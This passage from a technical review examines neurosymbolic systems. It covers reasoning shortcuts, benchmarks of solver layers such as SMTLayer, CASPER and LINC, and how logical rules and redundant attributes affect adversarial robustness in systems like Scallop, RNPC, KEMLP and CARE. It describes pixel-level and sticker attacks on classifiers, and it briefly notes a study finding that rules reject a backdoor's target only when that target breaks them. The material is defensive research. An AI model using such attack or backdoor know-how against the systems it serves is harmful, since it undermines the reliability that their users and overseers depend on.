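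Learning the intended symbols is harder with real driving pictures. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to choose among four actions using 21 symbols, such as whether the road is clear. Its symbol score was 39.4%. Spreading raised this to 48.1%, labels to 60.5%, and both together to 61.7%, while the action score fell from 71.4% to 68.3%. Part of the problem was that annotators had often marked the symbols needed for a left turn as absent. According to the overview, researchers have tried four kinds of remedy on these pictures, including labels and prototypes, and none removed every shortcut.

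When shortcuts remain, engineers can at least estimate which symbols are unreliable. The bears method (2024) trains several networks, usually 5 to 10, to assign symbols differently while still getting the answers right. In the driving example, one network might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might classify red lights as pedestrians, but all of them have to recognise green lights. Averaging their predictions therefore gives high uncertainty for pedestrians and red lights and low uncertainty for green lights. The overview reports that bears identifies doubtful symbols better than other standard estimates of uncertainty, and that a later method based on diffusion models does as well or better with a single network. Neither method corrects the symbols, but engineers can use the estimates to decide which ones to label first. In tests, choosing labels with bears required fewer of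 them than choosing by an ordinary network's uncertainty, because ordinary networks often assign high confidence to symbols they have learned wrongly.

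## Do solver layers improve accuracy, and under what conditions?

A network that has learned the intended symbols can apply its rule to combinations of symbols that never occurred in training. Solver layers have shown their largest gains in tests of this kind, where the training data cover only part of the problem and the rule supplies the rest. When the data cover the whole problem, an ordinary network sometimes does just as well.

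### SMTLayer's four tasks

Wang and colleagues tested SMTLayer on four tasks:

- **Digit addition.** Every training set had 60,000 pairs of images, but the smallest contained only the ten pairs of identical digits. The test set covered all 100 pairs.
- **Visual algebra.** The system receives a picture of an equation such as 3x + 3 = 18 and must find x. In training, the two digits on the left were always the same and x was always odd. The test equations had no such limits.
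- **Liar's puzzle.** Alice, Bob and Charlie each declare one of the others guilty or innocent, and only the guilty one lies. The 28,062 test puzzles combined speakers and accusations in ways that never occurred in the 9,400 training puzzles.
- **Visual Sudoku.** The system completes a board of handwritten digits, and only a fully correct board counts. Training used 10%, 50% or all of the boards from the SATNet study.

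The conventional network in the table has ordinary layers in place of the solver. SATNet must learn the rules, while Scallop is given the rules but can't express those for the last two tasks. Each entry is the test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, with the seconds per pass through the training data in brackets.

| Task | Conventional | SMTLayer | SATNet | Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
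| Addition, 10% of pairs | 10.0 (7) | 98.1 (75) | 10.0 (31) | 33.7 (96) |
| Addition, 25% | 32.5 (7) | 98.3 (75) | 34.2 (31) | 65.8 (96) |
| Addition, 50% | 51.5 (7) | 98.6 (76) | 54.8 (33) | 98.4 (97) |
| Addition, 75% | 76.1 (7) | 98.5 (75) | 78.4 (32) | 93.5 (96) |
| Addition, all pairs | 98.3 (7) | 98.5 (76) | 96.7 (34) | 98.6 (97) |
| Algebra, digits read separately | 24.1 (13) | 98.2 (168) | 19.6 (80) | 18.7 (603) |
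| Algebra, whole equation at once | 25.4 (11) | 25.4 (127) | 18.6 (53) | 21.3 (636) |
| Liar's puzzle | 54.2 (3) | 86.1 (29) | 84.6 (3) | – |
| Sudoku, 10% of boards | 0.0 (6) | 66.0 (136) | 0.0 (10) | – |
| Sudoku, 50% | 0.0 (28) | 73.1 (608) | 0.0 (45) | – |
| Sudoku, all boards | 0.0 (27) | 79.1 (1,199) | 63.2 (87) | – |

The column for conventional learning appears only in the preprint by Fredrikson and colleagues. The conference version has the same figures for the other three systems, but Fredrikson and colleagues still claim there that SMTLayer gets better results than conventional learning "on every benchmark". The preprint's figures contradict this for the second algebra setting, where the two methods get equal results and SMTLayer takes 11 times as long per pass.

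In digit addition, the conventional network's accuracy rises almost in proportion to the share of digit pairs in its training data. When trained only on pairs of identical digits, it gets 10.0% of the test right, about the share of identical pairs in the test. When trained on all pairs, it is about as accurate as SMTLayer. The addition rule in SMTLayer therefore raises accuracy by 88 percentage points when the training data cover a tenth of the pairs, and by almost nothing when they cover all of them. SMTLayer takes about 400 seconds to train, including pretraining, compared with about 36 for the conventional network.

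The number of training images was the same throughout, so the addition results don't show that SMTLayer needs fewer images. Sudoku is a better test of that. Trained on a tenth of the boards, SMTLayer solved 66.0%, slightly more than the 63.2% SATNet solved when trained on all of them. But SMTLayer was given the rules of Sudoku, and its digit reader was pretrained with Topan and colleagues' method of sorting digits by appearance. SATNet's score is the original figure, which benefited from leaked digit labels.

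The Scallop results show that having the rule does not guarantee high accuracy. After training on identical pairs, Scallop read about half of the digits correctly, while SMTLayer read about 99% correctly. Scallop's accuracy also fell from 98.4% to 93.5% when the share of pairs rose from 50% to 75%, which suggests that its training was unstable.

The rule isn't always necessary, either. Fredrikson and colleagues expected only SMTLayer to succeed at the liar's puzzle, because they thought the training puzzles didn't contain enough information to learn the logic. But SATNet learned enough to come within 1.5 points of SMTLayer, while taking about a tenth of the time per pass.

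The preprint also overstates SMTLayer's speed on Sudoku. According to its text, training on 10% of the boards took less than a tenth of the time SATNet needed for all of them. The times in the table work out to about a quarter, with 34 minutes for SMTLayer's 15 passes and 2.4 hours for SATNet's 100. The conference version drops this claim and gives 20 passes instead of 15. Wang and colleagues list speed as a limitation because the solver runs on CPU cores and can't process large batches in parallel as a GPU does.

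### Why one algebra setting failed

In the successful algebra setting, each digit arrives as a separate image, and the same network processes each one. In the other setting, a larger network receives the whole image and outputs all the digits at once, so it must also learn to ignore the letter and the arithmetic signs. The solver has the correct rule in both settings, but accuracy is 98.2% in the first and 25.4% in the second.

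According to Wang and colleagues, the second network learned the bias in its training data. For example, because the two digits on the left were always equal there, it could read one of them and report it twice. That works for 3x + 3 = 18, but it turns 3x + 5 = 20 into 3x + 3 = 20, which has no whole-number solution. A network that sees one digit at a time can't do this.

SMTLayer therefore handles covariate shift when the shift changes only how symbols are combined and the network recognizes each symbol independently of the others. The second condition depends on the network's design, so adding a solver doesn't ensure it. The experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from the bias, because the second network also had the harder task of finding the digits.

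### Giving both sides the rule

Most of these comparisons are between a system that is given the rule and one that must learn it from data that barely reveal it. They show that having the rule helps a lot, but not whether a solver layer is the best way to use it.

Neither version of the paper includes a stronger baseline that would have been easy to build for the addition test. The two digits in each training pair were identical, so half their sum was the digit. Anyone who knew this could have halved every label, trained an ordinary digit classifier, and added its predictions afterwards.

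The same problem affects more dramatic claims about sample efficiency. *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) compares two systems for Sudoku. NeurASP, which is given the rules, needed 25 training examples, while a network that had to learn them needed 216,000. But NeurASP's network only had to learn to read digits, while the other had to learn to solve the puzzles. The paper notes that the comparison shows what each approach requires, not which is better.

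*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) reports a fairer test. The baseline was a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) given the rule in words. In the paper's own system, VLC, the same model only identifies what is in the image, and a logic circuit compiled from the rule works out the answer. Fine-tuning used the smallest problems, such as images with three shapes, and the tests included problems of size five and seven with the same rule.

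| Task | Size | Model fine-tuned on answers | VLC, no fine-tuning | VLC, fine-tuned to recognise objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 3 | 79.7% | 54.6% | 86.5% |
| | 5 | 2.5% | 57.8% | 68.3% |
| | 7 | 1.4% | 52.1% | 53.1% |
| Exclusive-or of binary digits | 3 | 99.8% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| | 5 | 46.6% | 72.8% | 90.5% |
| | 7 | 52.0% | 60.3% | 83.8% |
| Do all objects of the same shape have the same colour? | 3 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
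| | 5 | 64.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% |
| | 7 | 57.8% | 92.2% | 97.4% |

The fine-tuned model did very well on problems of the size it had trained on. On larger problems, its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing for exclusive-or and to almost zero for addition, even though it had the rule in words. VLC was much more accurate on the larger problems, and its remaining errors came mostly from misread images. The version in the last column had an extra advantage because it trained on labels for the individual objects.

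No gradient passes through VLC's circuit, so VLC is not a solver layer. Its results suggest that separating reading from reasoning can protect against this kind of shift without training through a solver. The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model. Models with up to 32 billion parameters still scored about 50% on exclusive-or with five digits when they had to answer directly, but all of these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

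### Varying the rules and the amount of data

Digit addition has one fixed rule, but in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt generate random rules with the program NeSySy, which lets them vary how strict the rules are. In the main experiments, a task has ten numbers as input and 15 true-or-false outputs. The rules are clauses with three parts, such as "a or not b or c". Each clause excludes an eighth of the possible combinations of output values. With two clauses per output, a task has 30 clauses.

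To create the labels, the program first trains a network to produce varied outputs that tend to obey the rules. This network proposes an output for each input. If the output breaks a rule, a MaxSAT solver changes as few of its values as possible to make it valid. The researchers then compared four ways of learning the task:

- A plain network predicts each output separately and ignores the rules.
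- Exact repair uses a solver to replace the plain network's invalid outputs with the nearest valid ones, after training.
- CCN+, which corrects outputs in a fixed order, is part of the network during training and afterwards.
- A sequence model has no rules, but predicts the outputs one after another and takes the earlier ones into account.

With two clauses per output, the change in accuracy relative to the plain network, in percentage points, was:

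| Training examples | CCN+ | Exact repair | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +8.4 |
| 400 | 0.0 | +6.1 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| 8,000 | −0.9 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| 16,000 | −1.3 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

Exact repair can't lower accuracy here, because an output counts as correct only if all 15 values are right, and every label obeys the rules, so an output that breaks a rule is already wrong. It also can't raise accuracy by more than the share of outputs that break a rule. In a separate experiment with equally strict scoring, the plain network broke a rule in 10.5% of cases and repair raised accuracy by 3.9 points, so it found the right output for a little over a third of the invalid ones. The benefit shrinks with more data, probably because the network makes fewer invalid predictions.

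CCN+ also leaves valid outputs unchanged, so when it performs worse, the probable reason is that the layer changes what the network learns during training. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that CCN+ may suffer from shortcuts. Most of its gains and losses are small compared with the variation between runs, but the 1.3-point loss with 16,000 examples is about twice its standard error.

The gains also depend on how strict the rules are. The plain network did worst with about two clauses per output. Looser rules had little effect on the labels, and stricter ones left so few valid labels that the task became easy. A sample of 3,000 labels contained about 75 distinct labels with two clauses per output and only about 15 with four. The gains from exact repair and the sequence model were also smaller with four clauses per output, at 1.6 and 3.1 points.

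The sequence model did best in every setting, even without being given the rules. It broke them in 1.1% of cases with two clauses per output and in none with four. The plain network can't represent which outputs belong together because it treats them as independent. A constraint layer adds this information about dependence, among other things, but a more expressive network can learn it from examples. Such a network can't guarantee valid outputs on its own. Adding exact repair would guarantee them, and Buleshnyi and colleagues call this a natural next step.

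NeSySy may favour exact repair, because it creates labels with the same operation that exact repair uses to find the nearest valid output. Its rules are also random, unlike real expert knowledge, and its networks are small enough to train on a laptop.

### Numerical outputs and indirect labels

For numerical outputs, Buleshnyi and colleagues compared exact repair with the disjunctive refinement layer, which adjusts one number at a time. Exact repair reduced the plain network's average error slightly, and the reduction grew from 0.026 with the loosest rules to 0.050 with the strictest. The refinement layer increased the error, by 0.381 with two clauses per variable, and its preparation step ran out of time on stricter rules. It may do worse because an early adjustment can force a large one later.

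As the rules tightened, the plain network's predictions got closer to the labels but further from the region the rules allowed.

Another experiment also used indirect labels, as digit addition does. The training data showed only whether the hidden outputs satisfied a rule. DeepProbLog was given the rule, while a plain network had to learn the answer directly. The two did about equally well when the rule was very loose or very strict, and DeepProbLog did better in between. Making the hidden pattern more complex hurt the plain network but hardly affected DeepProbLog.

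DeepProbLog's advantage shrank when both systems had deeper networks, and with enough layers the plain network was about as good. The test used 30,000 examples and only five hidden outputs, so the result may not hold for harder rules. Still, a comparison using one small network can exaggerate the benefit of a solver.

### Larger problems

Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on larger outputs. CASPER is an enforcement layer that handles one variable at a time and replaces any forbidden choice with the most probable allowed one. On the Warcraft maps, their networks predicted a route directly, and the rules required only that the route be connected and reach the goal. They also tried using the layer only during training or only afterwards.

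| Use of CASPER | Cheapest route, 12 by 12 | Valid route, 12 by 12 | Cheapest route, 30 by 30 | Valid route, 30 by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 62.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Training only | 57.8% | 60.5% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| After training only | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Both | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% | 100% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from correcting the outputs after training. Training with the layer adds less than a point, which is within the variation between runs. In the NeSySy results, too, the most successful use of the rules was to repair outputs after training. SMTLayer's digit addition is different because the labels give only the sums, so the network needs the rule during training to learn the individual digits.

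On the larger maps, every route is valid but only about one in eight is the cheapest. Vlastelica and colleagues' system, which contains a shortest-path solver, found a cheapest route on 94.0% of maps of this size. Konathala and colleagues excluded such systems because they regard this as a different formulation of the task. For someone who needs the best route, though, the comparison shows that the choice of what the solver handles matters. If the solver only ensures that the route is connected, the network still has to solve most of the problem, whereas with a shortest-path solver it only has to estimate the cost of each tile.

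Timeouts in such comparisons also need careful interpretation. Konathala and colleagues allowed five seconds per training example, and semantic probabilistic layers exceeded that limit even on the small maps. Ahmed and colleagues had earlier trained the same kind of layer on maps of that size and got 78.2% of the routes exactly right. The two groups may have written the path rules differently, which can greatly change the size of the compiled circuit.

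Training time depends heavily on the type of layer. For sums of two digits, one pass took 1.5 seconds with CASPER, 4.1 with a semantic probabilistic layer and 58.4 with DeepProbLog. For sums of 16 digits, CASPER took 5.9 seconds and the other two timed out. For 1,024 digits, CASPER took 240 seconds. CASPER avoids SMTLayer's bottleneck because it uses a closed formula on the GPU instead of calling a solver.

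### Solvers and language models

In the same study, Konathala and colleagues added CASPER to Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model they had fine-tuned to fill in Sudoku boards. With CASPER, the model completed 65.3% of boards correctly, compared with about 25% for two approximate methods. The full system added another network that blanked out doubtful cells and a conventional logic solver that filled them in again. It solved 81.8% of boards with CASPER and 80.0% with the better alternative. Most of CASPER's advantage disappeared because the final solver could correct the same mistakes.

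This seems to be the closest that published tests from 2026 have come to a solver layer in a large language model. None appears to have involved training such a model by passing gradients through an SMT or MaxSAT solver inside it. As Marra and colleagues describe, developers of leading models instead let the model call solvers as tools and use solver feedback in training. For example, *SAT-RL* reports that training a model to call solvers over several turns improved its results both on the kinds of logic problem it had practised and on others.

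*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tested whether calling a solver makes a language model more consistent. It studied LINC, a method in which the model translates a problem into logical formulas and Prover9, a theorem prover, decides whether the conclusion follows. No gradient passes through the prover, and the model gets no extra training. For comparison, the same models also solved the problems using chain of thought, writing out their reasoning in words.

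The test used 81 problems in two versions. The altered version replaced some nouns with implausible ones without changing the logic, so a model that reasons from the premises should do equally well on both.

| Model | Chain of thought, original | Chain of thought, altered | LINC, original | LINC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 55.6% |
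| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9% | 90.1% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

When the problems were altered, LINC's accuracy changed by less than five points for every model, while chain of thought lost about 20 points or more with two of them. But chain of thought, which uses no solver, was more accurate than LINC with all five models on both the original and altered problems. A change of five points is only four answers, so the test is too small to rule out a modest drop for LINC.

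Translation was the weak point. Models sometimes gave related ideas separate names. If one formula uses "Dog" and another uses "CuteDog", the prover can't infer that every cute dog is a dog. Other mistakes stopped the prover from running at all in 341 of 2,040 attempts on a larger set of problems. When Bansal and colleagues sent the error messages back to the model, more formulas ran but fewer answers were right, because the rewritten formulas more often had the wrong meaning. Accuracy on the larger set rose for all five models when they were asked to explain each translation first, but it remained below that of chain of thought.

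*Sequent-Prover* (2026) addresses the same weakness by training models to write better formulas for SMT solvers. If a model leaves out a premise or reverses an implication, the solver can return a valid result for the wrong problem. After training, the models gave correct answers more consistently over repeated attempts, but the solver still checks only the formulas it receives.

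## Are networks with solver layers harder to mislead with small input changes?

A solver reasons correctly from whatever symbols it receives, so an attacker who slightly alters an image can change the answer only by changing the symbols the network produces. Logical rules might make this harder. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of an attack that makes a network detect a cat where there is none. If a second network detects no animal, the two outputs break the rule that every cat is an animal, and the system becomes less likely to answer "cat". The attacker now has to fool both networks in ways that satisfy the rule.

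This protection disappears when the false readings also satisfy the rules, as they always do in ordinary digit addition. If an attacker makes the network read the 3 in 3 + 5 as an 8, the solver returns 13. The rules can't expose the error because they allow any pair of digits.

### How a true rule can spread the damage

*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) gives an example in which a rule makes an attack worse. A network classifies two images of digits from 1 to 4, and the rule is that the digits must add up to 5. The correct digits are 1 and 4. The network gives the first digit a 0.9 probability of being a 1 and a 0.1 probability of being a 2. The second image is so unclear that each digit gets about 0.25, with 4 very slightly ahead.

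The attacker alters only the first image, so that 1 now gets a probability of 0.1 and 2 gets 0.9. Without the rule, the system answers 2 and 4, which gets one digit right. With the rule, it must choose a pair that adds up to 5, and the most probable one is 2 and 3. Both digits are now wrong, including the one in the unaltered image, and the system is about 90% confident in its answer.

The result would be different if the second image were clear. Suppose the network gave 4 a probability of 0.97 and each other digit 0.01:

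| Second image | Weight of 1 and 4 | Weight of 2 and 3 | Answer with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | 2 and 3 (both wrong) |
| Clear | 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 1 and 4 (both right) |

So the same rule can spread an error or repair it, depending on how well the network reads the unaltered image. Even if both images are clear, an attacker who can alter both could aim for 2 and 3. Teso concludes that protecting a single network isn't enough, and warns that knowing the rules may help an attacker find the smallest change that flips a chosen output. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) similarly finds that rules can reject a backdoor's target answer only if that answer violates them.

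### Scallop models against matched networks

Richards and colleagues compared Scallop models with plain networks on six tasks. Both used the same kind of network to process the images or sound. In the digit tasks, the plain network had two extra layers that learned to add or count, while the Scallop model had a program that did this exactly. The attacker had full access to both, including the program. For digits, the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and had 100 steps to find the best change.

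They measured the share of a model's accuracy that the attack destroyed:

attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

The attack success rate is relative to clean accuracy, so a model that drops from 90% to 45% gets the same score as one that drops from 20% to 10%. The table also gives accuracy under attack, calculated as clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. Where Scallop has two figures, they are the range across models that keep different numbers of proofs.

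| Task | Attack success, plain | Attack success, Scallop | Accuracy under attack, plain | Accuracy under attack, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 digits | 8.0% | 4.5–4.9% | 90.5% | 93.8–94.2% |
| Sum of 3 digits | 18.1% | 6.6–6.7% | 79.9% | 91.2–91.3% |
| Sum of 5 digits | 99.1% | 10.4–11.3% | 0.3% | 85.9–86.3% |
| Number of 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% | 66.9% | 89.3–91.5% |
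| Objects in photos (CIFAR-10) | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% | 2.2% | 1.9–4.1% |
| Plant species from leaves | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% | 34.5% | 18.2–26.0% |
| Connected dots (Pathfinder) | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% | 20.8% | 0.7–2.1% |
| Spoken words | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% | 29.0% | 11.1–16.2% |

The attacks differed in strength between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

Scallop's advantage on sums of five digits is less convincing evidence of robustness, because the plain network got only 28.3% right even without an attack. Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer test, because both kinds of model got about 98% right on clean images. On that task, the attack lowered the plain network's accuracy much more.

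The rule of addition can't have rejected any false readings here, since every set of digits has a valid sum. A rough calculation suggests that the program adds neither protection nor any new weakness. If the digit reader gets 97% of digits right under attack, and its errors are independent, it should get 94.1% of two-digit sums right, 91.3% of three-digit sums and 85.9% of five-digit sums, which almost exactly matches the Scallop results. The plain network has to learn addition, which gives the attacker something else to exploit, more so as the number of images grows.

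On CIFAR-10, Richards and colleagues report higher accuracy under attack for three of the four Scallop models (2.5% to 4.1%) than for the plain network (2.2%), although they write that the plain network did better. The difference hardly matters, because every model scored below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

### Where the rules made things worse

In Pathfinder, the task is to decide whether a path connects two dots. The network reports which of the 1,024 pixels contain dots and which neighbouring pixels are linked, and the program checks whether the links connect the dots. When Richards and colleagues plotted these outputs, they found that the models had learned a reasoning shortcut. The models reported the same links for every image and switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer.

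That would explain why the attack almost always succeeded, because an attacker has to flip only one symbol. But the study didn't test a Scallop model with the right symbols, so it can't show that the shortcut was the cause. The attack also ran for only 10 steps, because the Scallop models were slow to evaluate. A longer attack might have reduced the plain network's accuracy further and narrowed the gap.

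The speech task was to recognise one of 13 short words. The Scallop models identified up to six speech sounds and used a program to match them to a word, while the plain network chose the word directly. Two of the four Scallop models were slightly more accurate than the plain network on clean recordings, yet all four did much worse under attack. The program may not be the only reason, since the two kinds of model also used different loss functions in training.

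On Leaves, the plain network also kept more of its accuracy under attack, so correct rules about real attributes did not protect the models there either.

### Accidental damage and small training sets

Richards and colleagues also tested images with ordinary corruptions such as fog, blur and rotation. This is a different kind of robustness from resisting changes chosen to fool a particular network. On corrupted images, the plain network got 50.4% of three-digit sums right and the Scallop models about 63%. When counting 3s and 4s among five digits, the plain network was right 70.4% of the time and the Scallop models 84% to 85%. The Scallop models had no such advantage on photos. On CIFAR-10, the plain network got 62.1% right and the Scallop models 55% to 58%, and on leaves the results were about equal.

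Scallop's advantage on the arithmetic tasks was even larger with little training data. After training on 5% of the data for three-digit sums, the plain network got 17.8% right on clean images and about 5% under attack, while Scallop got 91.7% on clean images and about 81% under attack. On the counting task, where the plain network still performed well with the smaller training set, it got 68% right under attack and Scallop got 86%.

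The same experiment shows that relative measures of robustness can mislead. On corrupted three-digit sums, Scallop got 50.6% of the examples right and the plain network only 10.7%. The plain network still looks more robust in relative terms, because corruption removed 39.8% of its accuracy and 44.8% of Scallop's, but it lost a smaller share because it was less accurate to begin with.

For speech and CIFAR-10, smaller training sets gave Scallop no consistent advantage under attack.

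### Why spare information matters

A rule can expose a misreading only if the symbols contain more information than the answer needs. Richards and colleagues instead chose the fewest concepts that would distinguish the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In their list, an aeroplane and a car differ only in whether they have wings, and a deer and a horse only in whether they have antlers. An attacker who changes that one concept gets another valid answer, so the program doesn't reject it.

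Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, measure this spare information. Let d be the smallest number of attributes in which any two classes differ. The radius is then:

r = (d − 1)/2, rounded down

If at most r attributes are wrong, the combination is still closer to the right class than to any other. Error-correcting codes use the same principle to repair damaged messages. For the CIFAR-10 concepts, d is 1 and r is 0, so not even one wrong attribute can be corrected.

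One of their tests used sums of three digits, but allowed only ten combinations, such as 6 3 7 and 9 6 8. Any two of the ten differ in all three positions, so d is 3 and r is 1. If an attacker makes the network read the 6 as a 9, the result is 9 3 7, which isn't one of the ten. It differs from 6 3 7 in one position and from every other allowed combination in at least two, so the system can recover 6 3 7. In ordinary addition, 9 3 7 would be a valid way to get 19.

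Their systems have two parts. Neural networks read the attributes, and a probabilistic circuit, learned from data, gives the probability of each class for every combination of attributes:

P(class | image) = Σ P(combination | image) × P(class | combination)

Chen and Zhao prove that an attack can't change the class probabilities by more than it changes the probabilities of the combinations of attributes. That change is no larger than the sum of the changes to the individual attributes. They measure each change as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The circuit therefore adds no weakness, which fits the pattern in the Scallop sums.

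The proof works because the circuit only averages over the possible readings. The same argument applies to DeepProbLog's sum over assignments, but not to a layer that removes forbidden outputs and rescales the rest, as in Teso's example. Rescaling divides the remaining outputs by their total, which can magnify a small change when that total is small.

Averaging alone doesn't use the spare information fully. Suppose a no-entry sign has the attributes red, circle and slash, and an attacker changes the colour to blue. No sign is a blue circle with a slash, so the ordinary circuit may give this combination little weight for "no entry". The robust version, RNPC, adds up the probabilities of all combinations within r errors of each class, so it counts the blue version as evidence for "no entry" and the attack has little effect.

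Chen and Zhao attacked one attribute at a time. With changes of up to 0.11 per pixel, the networks almost never classified the attacked attribute correctly. On a five-digit task with a radius of 2, the ordinary circuit's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. RNPC's advantage tended to shrink when the attack targeted more attributes than the radius allows for. On synthetic face images, RNPC and the ordinary circuit did about equally well.

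On traffic signs, RNPC's advantage gradually disappeared as the attack grew stronger, which revealed a weakness in the approach. The attributes were colour, shape, symbol and text, and the radius was 1, so one wrong attribute should have been harmless. But every diamond-shaped sign in the data was white, so a network could use the shape to judge the colour, and an attack on one attribute also damaged the others. Training the attribute readers on attacked images reduced this effect and restored the advantage.

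Spare attributes therefore help only if the networks read them separately, from different evidence. Chen and Zhao mention that an engineer could increase the radius by listing an attribute several times, but they call this approach naive. Copies from the same reader would all fail together, so the larger radius would not make the system harder to mislead.

Real tasks often have less spare information than these tests. The full set of German traffic signs has a radius of 0, so Chen and Zhao selected and grouped signs to raise it to 1. They also restricted the combinations in the digit and face tasks. They designed their attacks to make attributes wrong, but an attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer could aim for the valid combination that is easiest to reach.

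A larger assumed radius isn't always better. When it was set to 5 in the five-digit task, every combination counted towards every class, so the answer no longer depended on the image. Accuracy was 29.9% with or without the attack.

### Earlier systems with extra detectors

Checking one network against others predates these circuits. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) added detectors for shapes and other features to a network that recognises traffic signs. Their system, KEMLP, uses two kinds of rule. Under a permissive rule, a feature is enough to identify the sign, as an octagon is for a stop sign. Under a preventive rule, the sign must have the feature, so a sign classified as a stop sign is suspect if no octagon is detected. Each rule and each network has a learned weight, and KEMLP chooses the most probable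 answer.

For a simplified case with n equally good detectors for each kind of rule, they prove:

average accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

The average covers clean and attacked images. α is how often a detector correctly gives its evidence, and ε is how often it does so when it shouldn't. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the bound is 63% for n = 2 and 99% for n = 10. Many mediocre detectors can therefore make up for a main network that fails under every attack.

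The proof assumes that the detectors make independent errors once the true sign and the presence of an attack are fixed. That assumption failed in Chen and Zhao's traffic-sign test, where one change to the image damaged several readings at once.

Stickers and similar physical attacks on stop signs reduced the main network's accuracy to 5%, while KEMLP got 87.5% right. Under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, the main network got 43.1% right and KEMLP got 71.8%. However, these attacks used only the main network's gradients, so the results show that the detectors can correct a main network that has failed, but not what happens when an attacker with full access also targets the detectors. Gürel and colleagues did test attackers who trained a copy of the whole system and attacked the copy, but this is usually a weaker attack.

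### When a failed attack proves little

Gürel and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner titled "Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security". Most attacks follow the gradient to find a harmful change to the input. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail, even though a harmful change may be easy to find another way.

Solver layers are especially prone to this problem. In the earlier two-path example, the solver picks path A, which costs 2, over path B, which costs 3. Raising the predicted cost of A by slightly more than 1 makes the solver switch to B, but the exact gradient is zero, which wrongly suggests that an attacker can't change the choice. The substitute gradients that engineers use for training may help an attacker more, but they are designed to correct a network's errors, not to find the input changes that most easily mislead it.

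An attacker can also ignore the solver and attack the symbols directly. For example, making an ordinary digit classifier read the 3 in 3 + 5 as an 8 changes the answer. This kind of attack doesn't depend on the gradient through the solver, so any test of a solver layer should include it.

Scallop does have ordinary gradients, although it ignores all but the likeliest proofs. Ignoring the other proofs probably doesn't explain its results. When Richards and colleagues took a model trained with three proofs and kept only the best one at test time, the attack success rate on three-digit sums hardly changed, from 6.6% to 6.2%. But they report only one attack strength for each task, and the one for digits, 0.03 per pixel, is mild. Chen and Zhao used changes of up to 0.11, though on different networks. The Scallop results therefore don't show how well the models would resist stronger attacks.

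### Proofs instead of attacks

A proof avoids this uncertainty because it also covers changes that no attack has found. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives such proofs for a system similar to KEMLP. A main network identifies the animal in a photo, and up to 113 others, called sensors, identify attributes such as "furry" and groups such as "big cat". Rules with learned weights connect the networks' outputs. Exact reasoning with so many rules would take too long, so another neural network approximates it.

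The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, which takes the most frequent answer over many noisy copies of the image. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most frequent answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. No attack can change the answer if the overall change to the image is smaller than:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 1, p₁ = 0.98 and p₂ = 0.02, R is about 2.05. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A change of 2 spread evenly over a photo of the size used here alters each pixel value by about half a per cent of the brightness range, though an attacker may concentrate the change in one area.

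The table gives the share of 500 test photos that each system identified correctly with a guarantee for changes of size 2.

| System | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best method without sensors | 36.0% |
| One network trained on both animals and attributes | 34.0% |
| CARE with 10 sensors | 29.2% |
| CARE with 30 sensors | 40.8% |
| CARE with 50 sensors | 49.0% |
| CARE with 70 sensors | 57.8% |
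| CARE with all sensors | 61.8% |

This is the best evidence that redundant, separately read attributes improve robustness. Attribute labels alone don't explain the gain, because a single network with the same labels (second row) did no better than the methods without them. Zhang and colleagues also found that an attack on one sensor usually fooled only a few of the others. In one example, an attack made the main network classify a dolphin as a panda. It also fooled the sensors for spots and paws, but not those for flippers and swimming, and CARE still classified the image as a dolphin.

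The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On traffic signs, certified accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.4%. In detecting malicious PDF files, the reported improvement was from 22.6% to 54.5%, but a single network that also learned the extra features reached 53.8%, so nearly all the benefit came from the additional labels.

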